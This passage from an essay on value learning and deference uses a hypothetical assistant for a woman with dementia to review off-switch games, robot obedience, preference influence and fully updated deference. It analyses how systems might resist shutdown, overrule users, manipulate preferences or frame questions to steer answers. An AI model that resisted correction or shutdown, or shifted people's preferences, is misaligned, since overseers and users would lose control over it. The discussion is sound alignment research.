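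When Ruth chooses the vegetarian dish at only 4 of 20 suppers, random error is no longer a good explanation, because more noise moves her choices towards 10 in 20 and never past it. Someone tossing a coin would choose the vegetarian dish four times or fewer in about 6 of every 1,000 runs of 20 suppers, so it could be luck, but not if the pattern lasts another month. The engineer must either record that Ruth now prefers meat or assume a systematic bias, an error that keeps favouring the same dish. Perhaps the app lists the meat dish first and she takes the first thing she sees.

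*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that researchers can replace simple noise with models of irrationality like this one. The assistant could test the idea by listing the vegetarian dish first. If Ruth then chose it 16 times in 20, her choices were following the position on the screen. Each such test checks for one bias that someone has already thought of.

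### Why watching her for longer doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of observation is enough to infer a person's preferences. They call whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour a "planner", including all her biases, lapses and confusions. They then imagine an observer who knows what Ruth would do in every possible situation and looks for a planner and a reward function that together produce this behaviour.

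They prove that for any reward function, some planner fits the observed behaviour. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce Ruth's actual behaviour whatever reward function it starts from. Everything Ruth does is consistent with "Ruth wants to stay vegetarian and her illness makes her order sausages", but also with "Ruth wants sausages" and with "Ruth has longed for meat for ten years and ordered the wrong thing every evening".

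Inverse reinforcement learning has long had a milder version of this problem. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that many reward functions explain the same behaviour, even when the person chooses perfectly. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because adding ten points to every outcome doesn't change Ruth's ranking. Observing a perfect chooser in more varied situations can remove much of the rest. But if the chooser may be irrational in unknown ways, the ambiguity remains no matter how many situations the observer sees.

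When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested that idea by measuring an explanation's simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that could express it. Some very short explanations of Ruth's behaviour are absurd. She might want nothing and be following a script, want exactly what she does at every moment, or want the reverse and take the worst option every time. A program for any of these needs only a description of her behaviour and a few extra lines. Every explanation must contain enough information to reproduce that behaviour, so none can be much shorter.

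Favouring the simplest explanation can't even distinguish Ruth's values from their opposites. If a sensible planner and reward function explain her behaviour, reversing the sign of both explains it equally well, and the program is about the same length.

A sensible account of Ruth needs more information than the absurd ones because it has to specify how much each weakness distorts each choice. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay. The effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and an adequate account would have to state by how much. People also disagree about what is irrational. In one study they cite, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, some people changed their minds about which answer to a puzzle was rational after hearing an argument for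 the other answer. Behaviour alone doesn't contain the information needed to settle such disagreements.

These claims are not equally well supported. The proof that any reward function fits is complete, though trivial. The result about short absurd explanations holds for programming languages that the authors consider reasonable, but they admit that one could invent a language in which it fails. The claim that sensible explanations are longer is a conjecture, which they support with examples like the ones above.

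One of the absurd explanations, that Ruth wants exactly what she does, would make a tempting product design because an assistant built on it would look very respectful. But it would never count any order as a mistake, even if Ruth ordered pork thinking it was soya.

The theorem applies to an observer who assumes nothing, and nobody is in that position. Ruth's daughter doesn't seriously consider that her mother secretly hated lentils for a decade. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people constantly judge each other's wishes and lapses and often agree, so people must share assumptions that they didn't get from watching behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and argue that a value learner needs some too.

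### A capacity assessment as the missing assumption

Several assumptions would narrow the possibilities for Ruth. An engineer could fix β at 1 for the years before her diagnosis, which would help estimate her earlier values but not show whether she still holds them. The engineer could also assume that values change slowly, so a sudden drop in vegetarian orders must be error. But some people give up meat overnight after watching one documentary, and presumably some start eating it again just as quickly.

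He could also measure Ruth's reliability on choices where the right answer isn't in doubt, such as between a £20 note and a £5 note, or between sugar and salt for her tea. He could estimate β from her mistakes, but he would have to assume that the same value applies to her choices about supper. Armstrong and Mindermann mention research that trains a model of a person's planning in this supervised way, while assuming that the person is close to noisily rational.

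The theorem concerns behaviour, so it does not cover evidence from the brain, such as a scan. But someone would still have to decide which patterns of brain activity count as wanting something and which count as reflexes.

A clinician's assessment of capacity looks like a natural basis for setting β. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a parameter that works as the inverse of β, and defines it as the degree of confidence in a person's ability to choose the best actions. A clinician who has just questioned Ruth has judged something very similar. That judgment rests partly on evidence other than the choice itself, such as whether she can explain what the options involve. It also applies to only one decision, so β could be low for the omelette and high for the care home.

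In the earlier calculation, a sausage after five vegetarian suppers lowered the probability of the vegetarian candidate from 96 to 70 per cent. Suppose a clinician finds that Ruth lacks the capacity to decide whether to give up vegetarianism, and the engineer sets β to 10 for orders made since then. The same sausage now lowers the probability by less than one percentage point. (Whether the assistant should order it anyway, because she asked, is a question about deference.)

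Because the high β makes Ruth's new orders barely count, the program's estimate of her values still rests on her old orders. We can't tell what Ruth wants now, but the program in effect treats her values as unchanged. The clinician never said they were, and someone can lose the abilities that an assessment tests and also come to care about different things. To keep the old estimate, the engineer needs a second assumption, either that Ruth's values outlast her capacity or that her earlier values should count even if they have since changed.

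Noise is also the wrong model for some kinds of incapacity. Suppose Ruth's daughter suggests the care home forty times, and Ruth refuses each time because she never remembers falling. One candidate reward function scores staying at home 3 points above moving, another scores the two equally, and each starts with a probability of 50 per cent. Even with β at 10, forty refusals raise the first candidate to 99.6 per cent. The program treats the refusals as forty independent pieces of evidence, although they all come from one gap in her memory. To avoid this, the engineer would have to model the gap and work out what Ruth would choose if she knew about the falls.

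Finally, nobody knows which β to use, because a yes-or-no verdict on capacity does not give an error rate. A competent woman who eats a fourth slice of cake may be acting against her values by her own account, while a woman who can't follow a conversation about nutrition may still pick the soup she has loved all her life. To assign a β to each verdict, researchers would have to measure how often people with that verdict choose against their values, which would require already knowing those values.

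A capacity assessment can therefore supply a value learner's assumption about how far to trust a choice as evidence of a person's values, but not its assumption about what those values are when the choice is unreliable.

### Change and noise in healthy people

Telling a change of values from noise is hard even in people without dementia. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked members of the public to choose which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependants, drinking habits and past violent crimes. Participants judged 60 pairs in a session and could complete up to five sessions, about two days apart on average. Six pairs came up twice in every session, with the features and the patients reordered each time so that people wouldn't recognise them.

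Of 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions. On average they changed their answer to a repeated pair between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. They changed their answers less often when nearly all the features favoured one patient than when the features split four against four. The noisy-choice formula predicts this pattern, since a smaller gap in value means more reversals. So if Ruth had strayed from her usual choice one time in 20 while she was well, that would not have been a sign that anything was wrong.

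The researchers also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session and checked whether the models from different sessions agreed. This gave them one measure of how stable a person's answers were and another of how stable the underlying policy was. An engineer might hope to use these measures to distinguish between the two explanations of Ruth's suppers. Noise should make her answers erratic without changing the policy behind them, while a change of values should change the policy.

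When the researchers split the group at the median on each measure, most participants fell on the same side for both, with 147 steady and 153 unsteady. Only 55 gave erratic answers from a stable policy, and only 49 gave steady answers from a shifting one. Some of this overlap may be an artefact, because a model fitted to 60 noisy answers will shift even if the person's policy doesn't. An assistant watching Ruth would also have difficulty telling noisy choices from a changing policy.

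Instability also made people harder to predict. Neural networks trained on individual people's answers had error rates 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady on both measures than for people who were steady on both. In three of the four tests, predictions for the unsteady group also got worse as the number of comparisons since training increased.

Participants with steady answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, in which case an AI system should probably learn from their earlier, more careful answers. Or they may have been working out what mattered to them, in which case it should learn from the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that these explanations can't be told apart using choice data, and call this a fundamental limitation of learning from choices.

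Their participants were mostly under 50, judged strangers' cases with nothing at stake, and took part for a couple of weeks at most. Only about a third of those who passed the attention checks completed three sessions. The percentages may not apply to an old woman's choices of supper over ten years, but the difficulty of explaining a change from choices alone does, and is probably greater for her.

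Keswani and colleagues list several engineering tools for handling unstable preferences. Son and colleagues give more weight to a person's latest choices, and Chowdhury and colleagues make training robust to noisy answers. In Ruth's first month of choosing sausages, a method like Son's would move towards ordering meat, while one like Chowdhury's could well treat the sausages as errors and keep ordering lentils. Each method is reasonable if its designer is right about why her choices changed, but neither includes a way to find out.

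The study recommends collecting people's reasons as well as their choices. Ruth may be unable to give hers now, which is a reason to ask early. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes one version of the method in which the system requests new demonstrations in the situations where it is least certain. An assistant designed this way might have asked Ruth about care homes instead of observing her five-hundredth supper.

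### Which reward function to serve

Even if the assistant knew what Ruth valued at every stage, it would still need a rule for choosing which stage's values to follow. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models this problem. In the usual model of an AI system's task, the system's actions change the state of the world, and one fixed reward function scores the results. The paper's model adds the person's "cognitive state", which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the person from one state to another.

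The problem arises when no course of action is best according to every reward function the person might come to have. In their example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this now, but if he became a conspiracy theorist, he would want to see more of them and would want the system to have shown them to him all along.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for scoring what a system does. The last column of the table applies each rule to Ruth.

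| Rule | Whose judgement counts | Where it fails | Ruth's supper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment, about that moment | Rewards the system for making her easier to please | Meat, now that she wants it |
| Final reward | The person at the end, about everything | Gives the system even more reason to influence her, since her earlier objections count for nothing | Whatever Ruth at her most impaired would approve |
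| Initial reward | The person at the start, about everything | Locks in old preferences and may make her later self miserable | No meat, however much the refusal upsets her |
| Natural shifts | The person as she would have become without the system | Can't improve on that course, and can still encourage bad influence | Meat, because dementia is part of that course |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, if the system leaves her development unchanged | Often leaves the system almost nothing it may do | Meat, and perhaps no reminders of her principles |
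| Myopic reward | The present person, one step ahead | Can still influence her, and makes the system worse at its job | Meat tonight, with no thought of next week |
| Privileged reward | The one reward function that the designer considers correct | Someone has to pick it, and serving it can still push her away from it | Depends which Ruth the designer picks |
| Pareto rule with unambiguous desirability | All of them: each must find the result at least as good as having no system | May permit only inaction | Perhaps an omelette |

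The real-time rule can reward a system for changing a person's preferences, even though the person living through a moment seems the right one to judge it. In Bob's case, turning him into a conspiracy theorist loses the system 100 points at the first step, because he still hates it, but earns 100 at each later step, so the system gains overall from the third step on. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simplified class of cases, a system planning far enough ahead will always have a reason to change the person if she would give higher scores afterwards. An assistant that followed this rule would have no reason to help Ruth keep up her memory exercises if a more forgetful Ruth were easier to satisfy.

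Scoring everything by the initial reward function doesn't remove the motive for influence. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, but he would hate it if he became one. A system serving his initial reward function pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, unhappy, for an ambition he no longer has. The equivalent for Ruth is a daily fight over supper to uphold a principle she can't remember.

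The argument for final reward is that people's judgements usually improve with time, so they judge best in hindsight. (Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance between final reward and training chatbots on people's approval of finished answers.) In dementia, judgement gets worse with time, so final reward would rely on Ruth's view of her life when she is least able to remember it.

The natural-shifts rule has a related problem. It is meant to let people grow as they would have without a system steering them, so it excludes only changes caused by AI. Dementia changes Ruth without the system's involvement, and the rule therefore does not exclude those changes. Under the constrained version, the assistant reminding her why she gave up meat might even count as improper influence, because the reminder would alter the course her mind was taking.

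The paper's own Pareto rule works better for Ruth's supper than in most of the paper's examples. If inaction means no supper, the rule excludes the sausage, because the earlier Ruth would rather go hungry than eat pork. Both Ruths would rather have a cheese omelette than nothing, so the rule allows it. The rule doesn't help much with the care home, where inaction means staying put. As long as one of the reward functions ranks staying above moving, the assistant can't support the move, however often she falls.

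Carroll and colleagues don't think any of the eight solves the problem. They also find that changing an example's story, but not its mathematics, can change what people think the system should do. Ruth's case shows why. One woman decides that eating meat is fine after reading a book about farming, while another forgets why she ever minded. A model could represent both with the same change from one reward function to another, but most people would want to treat the women differently. Because the model combines beliefs, feelings and preferences into one cognitive state, it records that Ruth changed but doesn't separately record whether she understood. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each other acceptably through changes like these without a general theory.

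### Limits on change instead of a target

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the same model but object that the Pareto rule would often recommend doing nothing. They accept that any system people use for long will change what they want, so they try to limit how it changes their preferences. They also divide preferences into layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values. This division fits Ruth's case, since her wish for a sausage is a momentary want and her vegetarianism was closer to identity.

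They propose five constraints. A system should avoid setting the layers against each other ("inner coherence"). Looking back, the person should approve of how things went ("reflective endorsement"). The system shouldn't shift her preferences too far or too fast ("bounded influence") or make her factual beliefs less accurate ("epistemic integrity"). When the system is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open ("empowerment under uncertainty").

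Some of these constraints fail in dementia. If Ruth has entirely forgotten her vegetarianism, her layers no longer conflict, and eating meat every night is coherent. Reflective endorsement uses her preferences at the end of the period, so it has the same problem as final reward. Bounded influence limits the assistant's effect on her but doesn't account for the disease's. Kanwal and Tran mention that medical ethics uses capacity to separate autonomous preferences from those formed under coercion or pathology, but none of their constraints tests for it.

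Epistemic integrity is more useful. It would stop the assistant from telling Ruth that soya sausages are pork, at least if that belief shapes what she later wants. It would also allow the assistant to tell her about her falls if it has good evidence of them. The constraint covers only factual errors, so it offers no guidance if she hears all the facts about pigs and still wants the sausage.

Empowerment under uncertainty may be the most practical of the five, because an assistant can follow it without first deciding whether Ruth's values or her reliability changed. In the care home decision, it favours a two-week trial stay over selling her house, since she can return home after a trial. Kanwal and Tran sketch the idea without experiments, and leave open how much uncertainty should trigger this caution. Dementia also limits how long the family can keep both options open, because Ruth may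 keep falling while they wait, and after another year she may find it harder to settle in a new place.

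## Models of deference: when a system should follow a person's present choice

Ruth's assistant could keep her options open by asking her before it acts. Asking is useful only if her answer can change what the assistant does, and researchers have built formal models of when her answer should. In most of these models, the system tries to serve the person's values and follows her choice because she knows those values better than it does. This gives the system less reason to follow her choices as they become less reliable.

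### Asking before acting

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) studied whether a robot would let a person switch it off. A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. The paper proposed giving the robot the goal of maximizing the person's utility, while leaving it unsure what that utility is.

In their game, the robot has one plan. Carrying it out would give the person utility U, which she knows and the robot doesn't. The robot moves first, and both players receive the same payoff.

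| Robot's move | What happens | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Act | It carries out the plan and gives her no chance to stop it | U |
| Ask | It announces the plan and waits for her to allow it or switch the robot off | U if she allows it, 0 if she doesn't |
| Switch itself off | Nothing | 0 |

A rational person allows the plan when U is zero or more and stops it when U is negative. Asking her therefore keeps every good outcome and replaces every bad one with one worth zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with such a person, asking is never worse than the other two moves, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad for her.

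In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) retells an example by Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60 per cent chance that Alice says yes, in which case the hotel is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, Rob is 90 per cent sure that she wants the hotel, and asking is only slightly better than booking, at 40.5 compared with 40.

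The off switch can stand for any way of saying no, including Ruth telling her assistant that she doesn't want the lentils.

### When the person may be wrong

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then let the person make mistakes, using the noisy-choice formula that learning theorists use. They assume that the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prove that asking is best exactly when

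σ² × S > |μ| × C

Here S measures how steeply her chance of allowing the plan rises as the plan gets better for her, and C is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The left side grows when the robot is less sure and when her answers track her interests more closely. The right side is what the robot would expect to lose if her answers had nothing to do with U. If she answers by tossing a coin, S is zero and C is one half, so the robot expects to lose half of |μ| by asking.

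Their example of a person the robot shouldn't ask is a toddler travelling alone to preschool in a self-driving car. They say it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch, because the car's task is clear and a toddler would struggle to understand a fault in its driving, let alone respond well to one. They add that the argument depends on limited reasoning and clearly wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability.

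Like the toddler, Ruth reasons poorly about some decisions. But her assistant is much less sure what it should do than a car driving to a known address, and that uncertainty is a reason to ask her.

To see how the two considerations trade off in a simpler case, suppose the assistant is considering booking Ruth a two-week trial at the care home. The stay is worth either +10 or −10 by her own values, and the assistant assigns probability q to +10. If the assistant asks her, she judges the stay correctly with probability p, whether it is worth +10 or −10.

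Booking without asking is worth 10q − 10(1 − q), or 10(2q − 1). If the assistant asks, it gains 10 when the stay is good and she accepts, and loses 10 when the stay is bad and she accepts by mistake. That comes to 10pq − 10(1 − p)(1 − q), or 10(p + q − 1). When q is above one half, so that booking beats doing nothing, asking is better only if p is greater than q. (When q is below one half, asking has to beat doing nothing, and p must be greater than 1 − q.)

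| Assistant's confidence (q) | Book without asking | Ask, if she is right 60% of the time | Ask, if she is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.70 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 5.5 | 8.5 |

If Ruth is right 60 per cent of the time, the assistant overrules her when its confidence is 0.7, but asks her and follows her answer when its confidence is 0.55. At 0.95, it overrules even a person who is right 90 per cent of the time, which could describe a healthy adult making a difficult decision. The assistant compares her reliability, p, with its own confidence, so no fixed level of p marks the loss of capacity. A competent person would lose her say as the system got better at predicting her.

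The payoffs also leave out the value of making one's own decisions, which most people care about. The stay is worth the same to Ruth whether she agreed to it or the assistant booked it without her knowledge. If making the decision herself were worth more than 1 point to her, asking would be the better choice at a confidence of 0.7, even though she is right only 60 per cent of the time. A designer could add this value to the payoffs, but would have to decide how large it is and whether it shrinks as her understanding declines.

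The noisy-choice formula causes a problem here too, because it predicts that people choose more accurately when more is at stake. If Ruth is right 60 per cent of the time with 10 points at stake, the formula gives a choice noise (β) of about 25. With the same β and 50 points at stake, she would be right 88 per cent of the time. But Ruth may well be less accurate when more is at stake, choosing soundly about supper while badly confused about where to live. An assistant that estimated β from her supper choices would then trust her too much about the care home.

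Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) drop both the bell curve and the noise formula in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*. They show that the robot's best move depends on five numbers: the probability that the plan is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the person's chance of judging correctly in each case.

Because Ruth tends to refuse, the assistant should track her two kinds of error separately. Say its confidence is still 0.7, but a bad stay is now worth −40 points to her. Booking without asking is worth −5. If she is right 60 per cent of the time about good and bad stays alike, asking is worth −0.6, so the assistant should do nothing. If she instead recognises only 45 per cent of good stays but refuses 95 per cent of bad ones, she is still right 60 per cent of the time overall, but asking is worth 2.55. Her refusals lose her some good stays but protect her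 from nearly all the terrible ones. An assistant that used only her overall score would miss this and wrongly do nothing.

### When no answer comes

A patient in a coma can't answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if a person's response doesn't depend on U, asking can never beat the better of acting and doing nothing. Asking is the same as acting if the assistant counts silence as consent, and the same as doing nothing if it counts silence as refusal. If the assistant instead chooses whichever option has the higher expected value, it is using its own estimate and isn't deferring to anyone.

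If a system treats silence as refusal, what happens to a silent person depends on which option the designer labels as doing nothing. A rational person would pick the better option under either label. For a silent patient on a ventilator, "doing nothing" could mean leaving the machine running or not renewing a treatment that is due to end.

The game also doesn't let the assistant ask later, which is often the best option in delirium. Suppose Ruth has an infection and is right 60 per cent of the time tonight, but will be right 90 per cent of the time once it clears. If the assistant's confidence is 0.7 and the payoffs are 10 and −10, the expected payoff is 3 for asking tonight, 4 for booking without asking her, and 6 for asking after she recovers. Waiting is best as long as the delay reduces her payoff by less than 2 points.

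The assistant could ask Ruth's daughter instead. The same inequality would apply, with the daughter's reliability about Ruth's values in place of Ruth's own, but the assistant would then be deferring to the daughter rather than to Ruth.

### A robot that learns from orders

The off-switch game ends after one decision, but in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), a person gives an order at every step. A robot learns her values from these orders and chooses whether to follow each one. The paper compares this robot with one that always obeys, and calls the extra reward that the learning robot earns for her its "autonomy advantage". The learning robot can gain this advantage only by sometimes disobeying, because a robot that always obeys can do no better than her orders.

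"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that the best robot always obeys if and only if the person is rational. If she makes mistakes, a robot that acts on its average estimate of her values will eventually do better by refusing some orders. The less rational she is, the more the robot gains in the long run by overruling her, because more of her orders are bad. But this gain takes longer to arrive, because bad orders are poor evidence of what she wants.

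These results assume that the person's values never change and that she always chooses by the same rule, with the same amount of noise. Dementia violates the second assumption and perhaps the first. With a record as mixed as Ruth's, more orders may only increase the assistant's confidence in a wrong average.

Milli and colleagues also studied robots with a wrong model of the person. In their setting, a robot that picks whichever reward function makes the person's orders most probable will take the same actions even if it has the wrong value for β, because changing β only rescales its estimate. A wrong β can change the actions of the theoretically best robot, because it weighs the person's orders against its initial beliefs and β affects how much those orders count. Neither robot would be safe for Ruth, since her later orders are probably noisier than her earlier ones and a single β can't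 fit both.

Errors about what matters to her are more dangerous. The robot scores each option by its features, and Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model lacks relevant features disobeys more than it should and can do worse than one that always obeys. Suppose an assistant scores portions only by size and assumes that each extra gram is worth the same. Its model implies that she should want either the smallest portion or the largest, so it would never serve the medium one, however often she ordered it. A robot whose model includes extra, irrelevant features errs towards obedience and still earns an advantage in the end. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to choose a more complex model when in doubt.

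They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order for an initial period. For each order, it checks whether its model would have led it to obey if that order had been the first it had seen. If the model would have led it to obey well under 100 per cent of the orders, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should go on obeying. In simulations with an initial period of ten orders, this avoided much of the damage from missing features.

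Ruth would take that test in the week she set up her assistant. If swallowing became difficult nine years later, softness would start to matter in her food, and a test from the first week could not show that the model left it out. The assistant might then read her refusal of nut roast as confusion. The robot also stops obeying at the wrong time, because the change depends on how many orders it has seen rather than on her capacity. It might obey a new user in severe delirium and overrule a healthy one it had served for years.

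Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make sure robots err on the side of obedience. This advice is sensible for a user whose orders are mostly sound, but less useful for someone whose orders have become unreliable before anyone has a good model of her.

### What the record adds

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the person's response is the robot's only source of information. They warn that a robot with another source might disable its off switch, learn what it needs from that source, and then decide for itself. Ruth's assistant has such a source in her ten-year record.

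In the trial stay example, the payoffs are 10 and −10 and the assistant's confidence is 0.7. Suppose the record is right about the stay 75 per cent of the time and Ruth's answer is right 60 per cent of the time. Following the record is then worth 4.5, compared with 3 for following her answer. If the errors in the two are independent, the assistant can do slightly better by using both. When the record supports the stay, the assistant's confidence rises to 0.875, and it books without asking her. When the record counts against the stay, its confidence falls to about 0.44, and it asks her because asking is worth slightly more than doing nothing. Ruth would have a say only when her record left the assistant unsure, and she would have no way of knowing why it had consulted her about one plan and not another.

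In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model a person who first sends the system a message recording some of her choices, such as preferring one amount of butter in a risotto to another. The system estimates her utility from these choices, then acts, asks her or does nothing. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if she makes random errors and the system is certain of her utility, asking is never its best move. Even if the system is uncertain, asking may not be best.

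They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the system learned from 30 noisy choices. A system that kept a single best estimate, as a standard neural network does, never asked, while systems that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. An assistant that stores "Ruth is a vegetarian" as a settled fact is therefore likely to stop consulting her, even if nobody designed it to.

If answering a question burdens the person at all, a system that is certain of what she wants will never ask, even if she is perfectly rational. Ruth, for example, may find it distressing to hear about her falls again. But a badly designed assistant could avoid every difficult question on the grounds that it might distress her.

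Benavoli and colleagues also consider options that a person can't rank. In one version, two options are too close for her to tell apart and she accepts either. Asking her then has a set of possible payoffs instead of one, minus a small penalty for imprecision. A cautious system asks only if the worst of these payoffs is at least as good as acting or doing nothing, while a more permissive system asks if the best of them is at least as good. In another version, she has several utilities at once. Ruth's own home might be better for her independence and the care home better for her safety. The system can then rank one option above another only by a rule of dominance, such as being better on at least one count and worse on none. If each option is better on one count, the system is undecided. Benavoli and colleagues expect the system to ask more often in this version, because several utilities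 are harder to estimate than one.

A better reason to ask Ruth may be that she has no underlying preference between her kitchen and her safety. Her choice would then settle the matter, and more data could not replace it. But she would have to understand both sides of the trade-off, and her dementia is making that harder.

### When learning ends

A system that asks because it is uncertain may stop asking once it is no longer uncertain. This objection comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* illustrates it with an AI that considers three accounts of what is truly valuable. People reach for the off switch while the AI is acting on the first account, so it concludes that the first is wrong and that the other two are equally likely.

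An AI that expects to learn later which account is right, and is better than people at getting results, has a reason to resist letting them take over even while it is still uncertain. Letting them take over may look better than acting now, because they know which account is right and the AI could only aim for a compromise. But the AI would do better still by avoiding the switch, studying people until it knows which account is right, and then acting on that account itself.

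The AI defers because it thinks that people's behaviour follows the right account, so it should expect to learn something about that account by watching them. If designers tried to make it believe that it can't learn the answer this way, that belief would contradict its reason for deferring. If some uncertainty can never be resolved, the AI averages over the remaining possibilities and behaves as if it had a fixed goal.

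Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the dispute with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is. Uncertainty makes a system open to correction only about what it is uncertain about. Similarly, an assistant that was unsure which vegetarian dish Ruth would like might ask her about the dish every evening but never ask whether she was still a vegetarian.

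A system that learns values from choices may still need correcting, because observation can't identify an irrational person's values without further assumptions. If those assumptions are wrong, the system could become certain of the wrong answer and interpret her protests as more irrationality. The reply that a system doesn't need correcting once it has learned what someone wants is reasonable if the learning has succeeded.

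Arbital's argument mainly concerns very capable AI, but Ruth's assistant could reach the same position with ordinary abilities. It may run out of useful evidence because her choices have become too noisy to learn much from, or because she is in a coma. It would then average over its remaining uncertainty and act on the result, even if it had never understood her. Because Ruth's objections look like symptoms, a mistaken model of her could last much longer than a mistaken model of a healthy user, who can keep objecting until someone notices the error.

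### Failures with a clear-headed person

Neth argues that a system might not defer even to someone who chooses perfectly. The case for asking the person relies on a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, which shows that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. The theorem assumes that the system maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its probabilities correctly. A system that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may avoid information because the information could be misleading. In the most extreme version, the system judges each move only by its worst possible result. It would do nothing rather than ask a person who had even a 1 per cent chance of wrongly accepting a bad stay.

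Neth also cites proofs that correct updating is computationally intractable in general, and argues that an advanced system should allow for the possibility that it will update incorrectly. If the system has any such doubt, there is some situation in which it should refuse information. This rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that such situations are common.

His other, more practical argument is that the system might mishear the answer. In Russell's example with a range of −10 to 90, asking is worth only half a point more than booking. If Rob confuses yes and no more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, asking becomes the worse choice. With a range of −40 to 60, asking remains better until Rob mishears about 31 per cent of answers.

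This weakens the reassurance that the toddler argument doesn't apply to adults with physical disabilities. If someone thinks clearly but speaks indistinctly after a stroke, an assistant with poor speech recognition could stop deferring to her. The assistant should offer her a better way to answer, such as a card with two pictures, but the model allows it to proceed without her because it can't recognize her speech reliably.

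People may also know less than the system does. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that, in this case, even a system assisting perfectly rational people should sometimes avoid being switched off. For example, an assistant might know that the restaurant its user has booked has just closed because of food poisoning, but be unable to reach her to explain. Cancelling the booking without waiting for her permission would serve her well. More communication never lowers the best shared payoff that the person and the system can expect, but introducing limited communication can make the optimal system defer less.

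The assistant can tell Ruth that she fell on Tuesday. A healthy person who learned this could decide for herself. But if Ruth forgets it before she answers, the assistant still has information that she lacks.

### Deference as a rule

These problems arise because the system defers only when deferring gets better results. A designer could instead make deference a rule, so that when Ruth chooses a supper, the assistant orders it regardless of its estimate.

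If the assistant's confidence is 0.7 and Ruth is right 60 per cent of the time, always following her answer yields 1 point less per decision than acting on the estimate. This assumes that the assistant's confidence is accurate. If plans that it rates at 70 per cent are good for her only 50 per cent of the time, acting on the estimate is worth 0 and following her is worth 1. Following her does better whenever the true rate is below 60 per cent. The rule therefore protects against overconfidence, which is valuable when the assistant has no reliable way to check its model of her.

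A simple shopping app can easily follow such a rule because it has no goals that her orders could interfere with. The rule is harder to build into a system that plans ahead. One method tries to make the system indifferent to correction by giving it the same score whether or not it is corrected. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that earlier work on this approach could at best produce a robot with no preference between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves that agents meeting some conditions that seem harmless will often try to get a shutdown button pressed or keep it from being pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so.

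An assistant that had to obey Ruth but also wanted her to eat well would have a similar motive. It could ask about supper when she was tired and likely to agree, or describe the lentils more attractively, and still obey her answer exactly. A rule of deference therefore has to cover how the assistant asks the question as well as how it acts on her answer.

Someone also has to decide when the rule stops applying. If the assistant decides by comparing Ruth's reliability with its own confidence, the rule reduces to the inequality it was meant to replace. The designer could instead have the assistant follow her on every decision until a clinician or surrogate finds that she can't make that particular one. English law similarly presumes that adults have capacity until someone shows otherwise. If Ruth were found unable to make decisions about her house, the assistant would still follow her choices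 about supper. Its estimate of her reliability could prompt it to suggest an assessment, but would not authorise it to overrule her.

This arrangement would not help in emergencies that leave no time for an assessment, and it depends on a clinician or surrogate who does the job well. It also does not settle what to do when an earlier instruction conflicts with her present choice.

### Protecting her power to choose

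*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) describes a system that tries to preserve people's power rather than learn what they want. The paper defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. For each goal, the system estimates the probability that the person would achieve it if she tried, with a discount for delay. It squares these probabilities (the paper's suggested setting), adds them up, and takes the logarithm to base 2. If Ruth can reliably get either of two suppers, she has one bit of power over supper, and if she can get any of four, she has two bits.

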